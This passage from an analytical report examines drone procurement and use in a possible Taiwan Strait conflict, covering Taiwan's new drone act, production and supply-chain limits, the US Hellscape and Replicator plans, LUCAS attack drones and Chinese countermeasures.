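The act allows more money than the Cabinet requested, but the legislature has to approve it every year. The opposition argues that buying in stages will keep the drones from becoming outdated. Cathy Fang, an analyst at a government-funded institute in Taipei, supports buying in stages but says this doesn't require annual budget fights. *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports her warning that drone technology in Ukraine changes every three to six weeks. At that pace, a year's delay would make Taiwan miss 8 to 17 rounds of improvement. The first tenders could appear by the end of 2026, according to Liao's *Taiwan drone makers pursue dual-track growth on domestic defense orders* (2026).

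Factory capacity is not the main obstacle. The 208,200 attack drones would average about 38,500 a year, which is less than three months' output at 15,000 a month, although a coastal attack drone may be harder to build than an exported FPV. If Taiwan used about 4,250 a day, the highest rate assumed above for the PLA's beachhead, all 208,200 would last seven weeks.

Taiwan would find it much harder to replace lost drones than Ukraine has, because Ukraine can bring in parts overland from Poland. Taiwan still gets most of its battery cells and rare-earth magnets from China, which would presumably stop selling them in a war, and a blockade could keep out supplies from elsewhere. Taiwan therefore has more reason than Ukraine to stockpile drones and parts before a war starts, even if some become outdated.

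### American drones for the strait

The United States also wants to use cheap drones against an invasion fleet. In August 2023 its Pacific command began using "Hellscape" for the battlefield it imagined in the strait. The same month, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable uncrewed systems quickly. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, finds that many Chinese military experts take the American plan seriously and respect the idea of using large numbers of cheap drones, although a defence ministry spokesman said that its American supporters "should prepare to burn in hell". Some experts also see the plan as a ploy to weaken China's resolve and force it to spend heavily on defences.

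The LUCAS, a long-range attack drone that costs about $35,000, might fill this role. American engineers developed it by copying the Shahed, and US forces first used it in combat in the February 2026 strikes on Iran, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). The US Navy has launched one from the deck of the warship USS Santa Barbara (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). The 25,000 systems that article counts as delivered this year include counter-drone equipment as well as drones, and all of them went to the Middle East.

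*The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the US Army would like its units to fire such drones at enemy warships. Ships are harder to hit than the buildings that Shaheds usually strike, because they move. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone needs more than two hours to fly 400 kilometres, and in that time a ship moving at 20 knots covers about 80 kilometres. The drone would need updates by radio, which China could jam, or a sensor that could find the ship and tell it from others nearby. China has an easier task in using drones of the same class against Taiwan's runways, which do not move.

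CNAS finds that geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage because US forces would have to launch cheap drones from ships or from islands much closer to Taiwan than Guam is, within range of Chinese missiles. One proposed solution is to build the drones nearby. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Machina has a $9 million contract to show that it can make LUCAS drones at remote sites with robots housed in shipping containers. At $35,000 per drone, the contract would pay for only about 260, so it is a trial of the method rather than a source of mass production.

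Chinese experts cited by Easton propose countering the American drones with lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Troop transports would also need lasers or escorts. Attacking supply lines may be the most effective option, because even a factory in a container needs engines, electronics and warheads from elsewhere.
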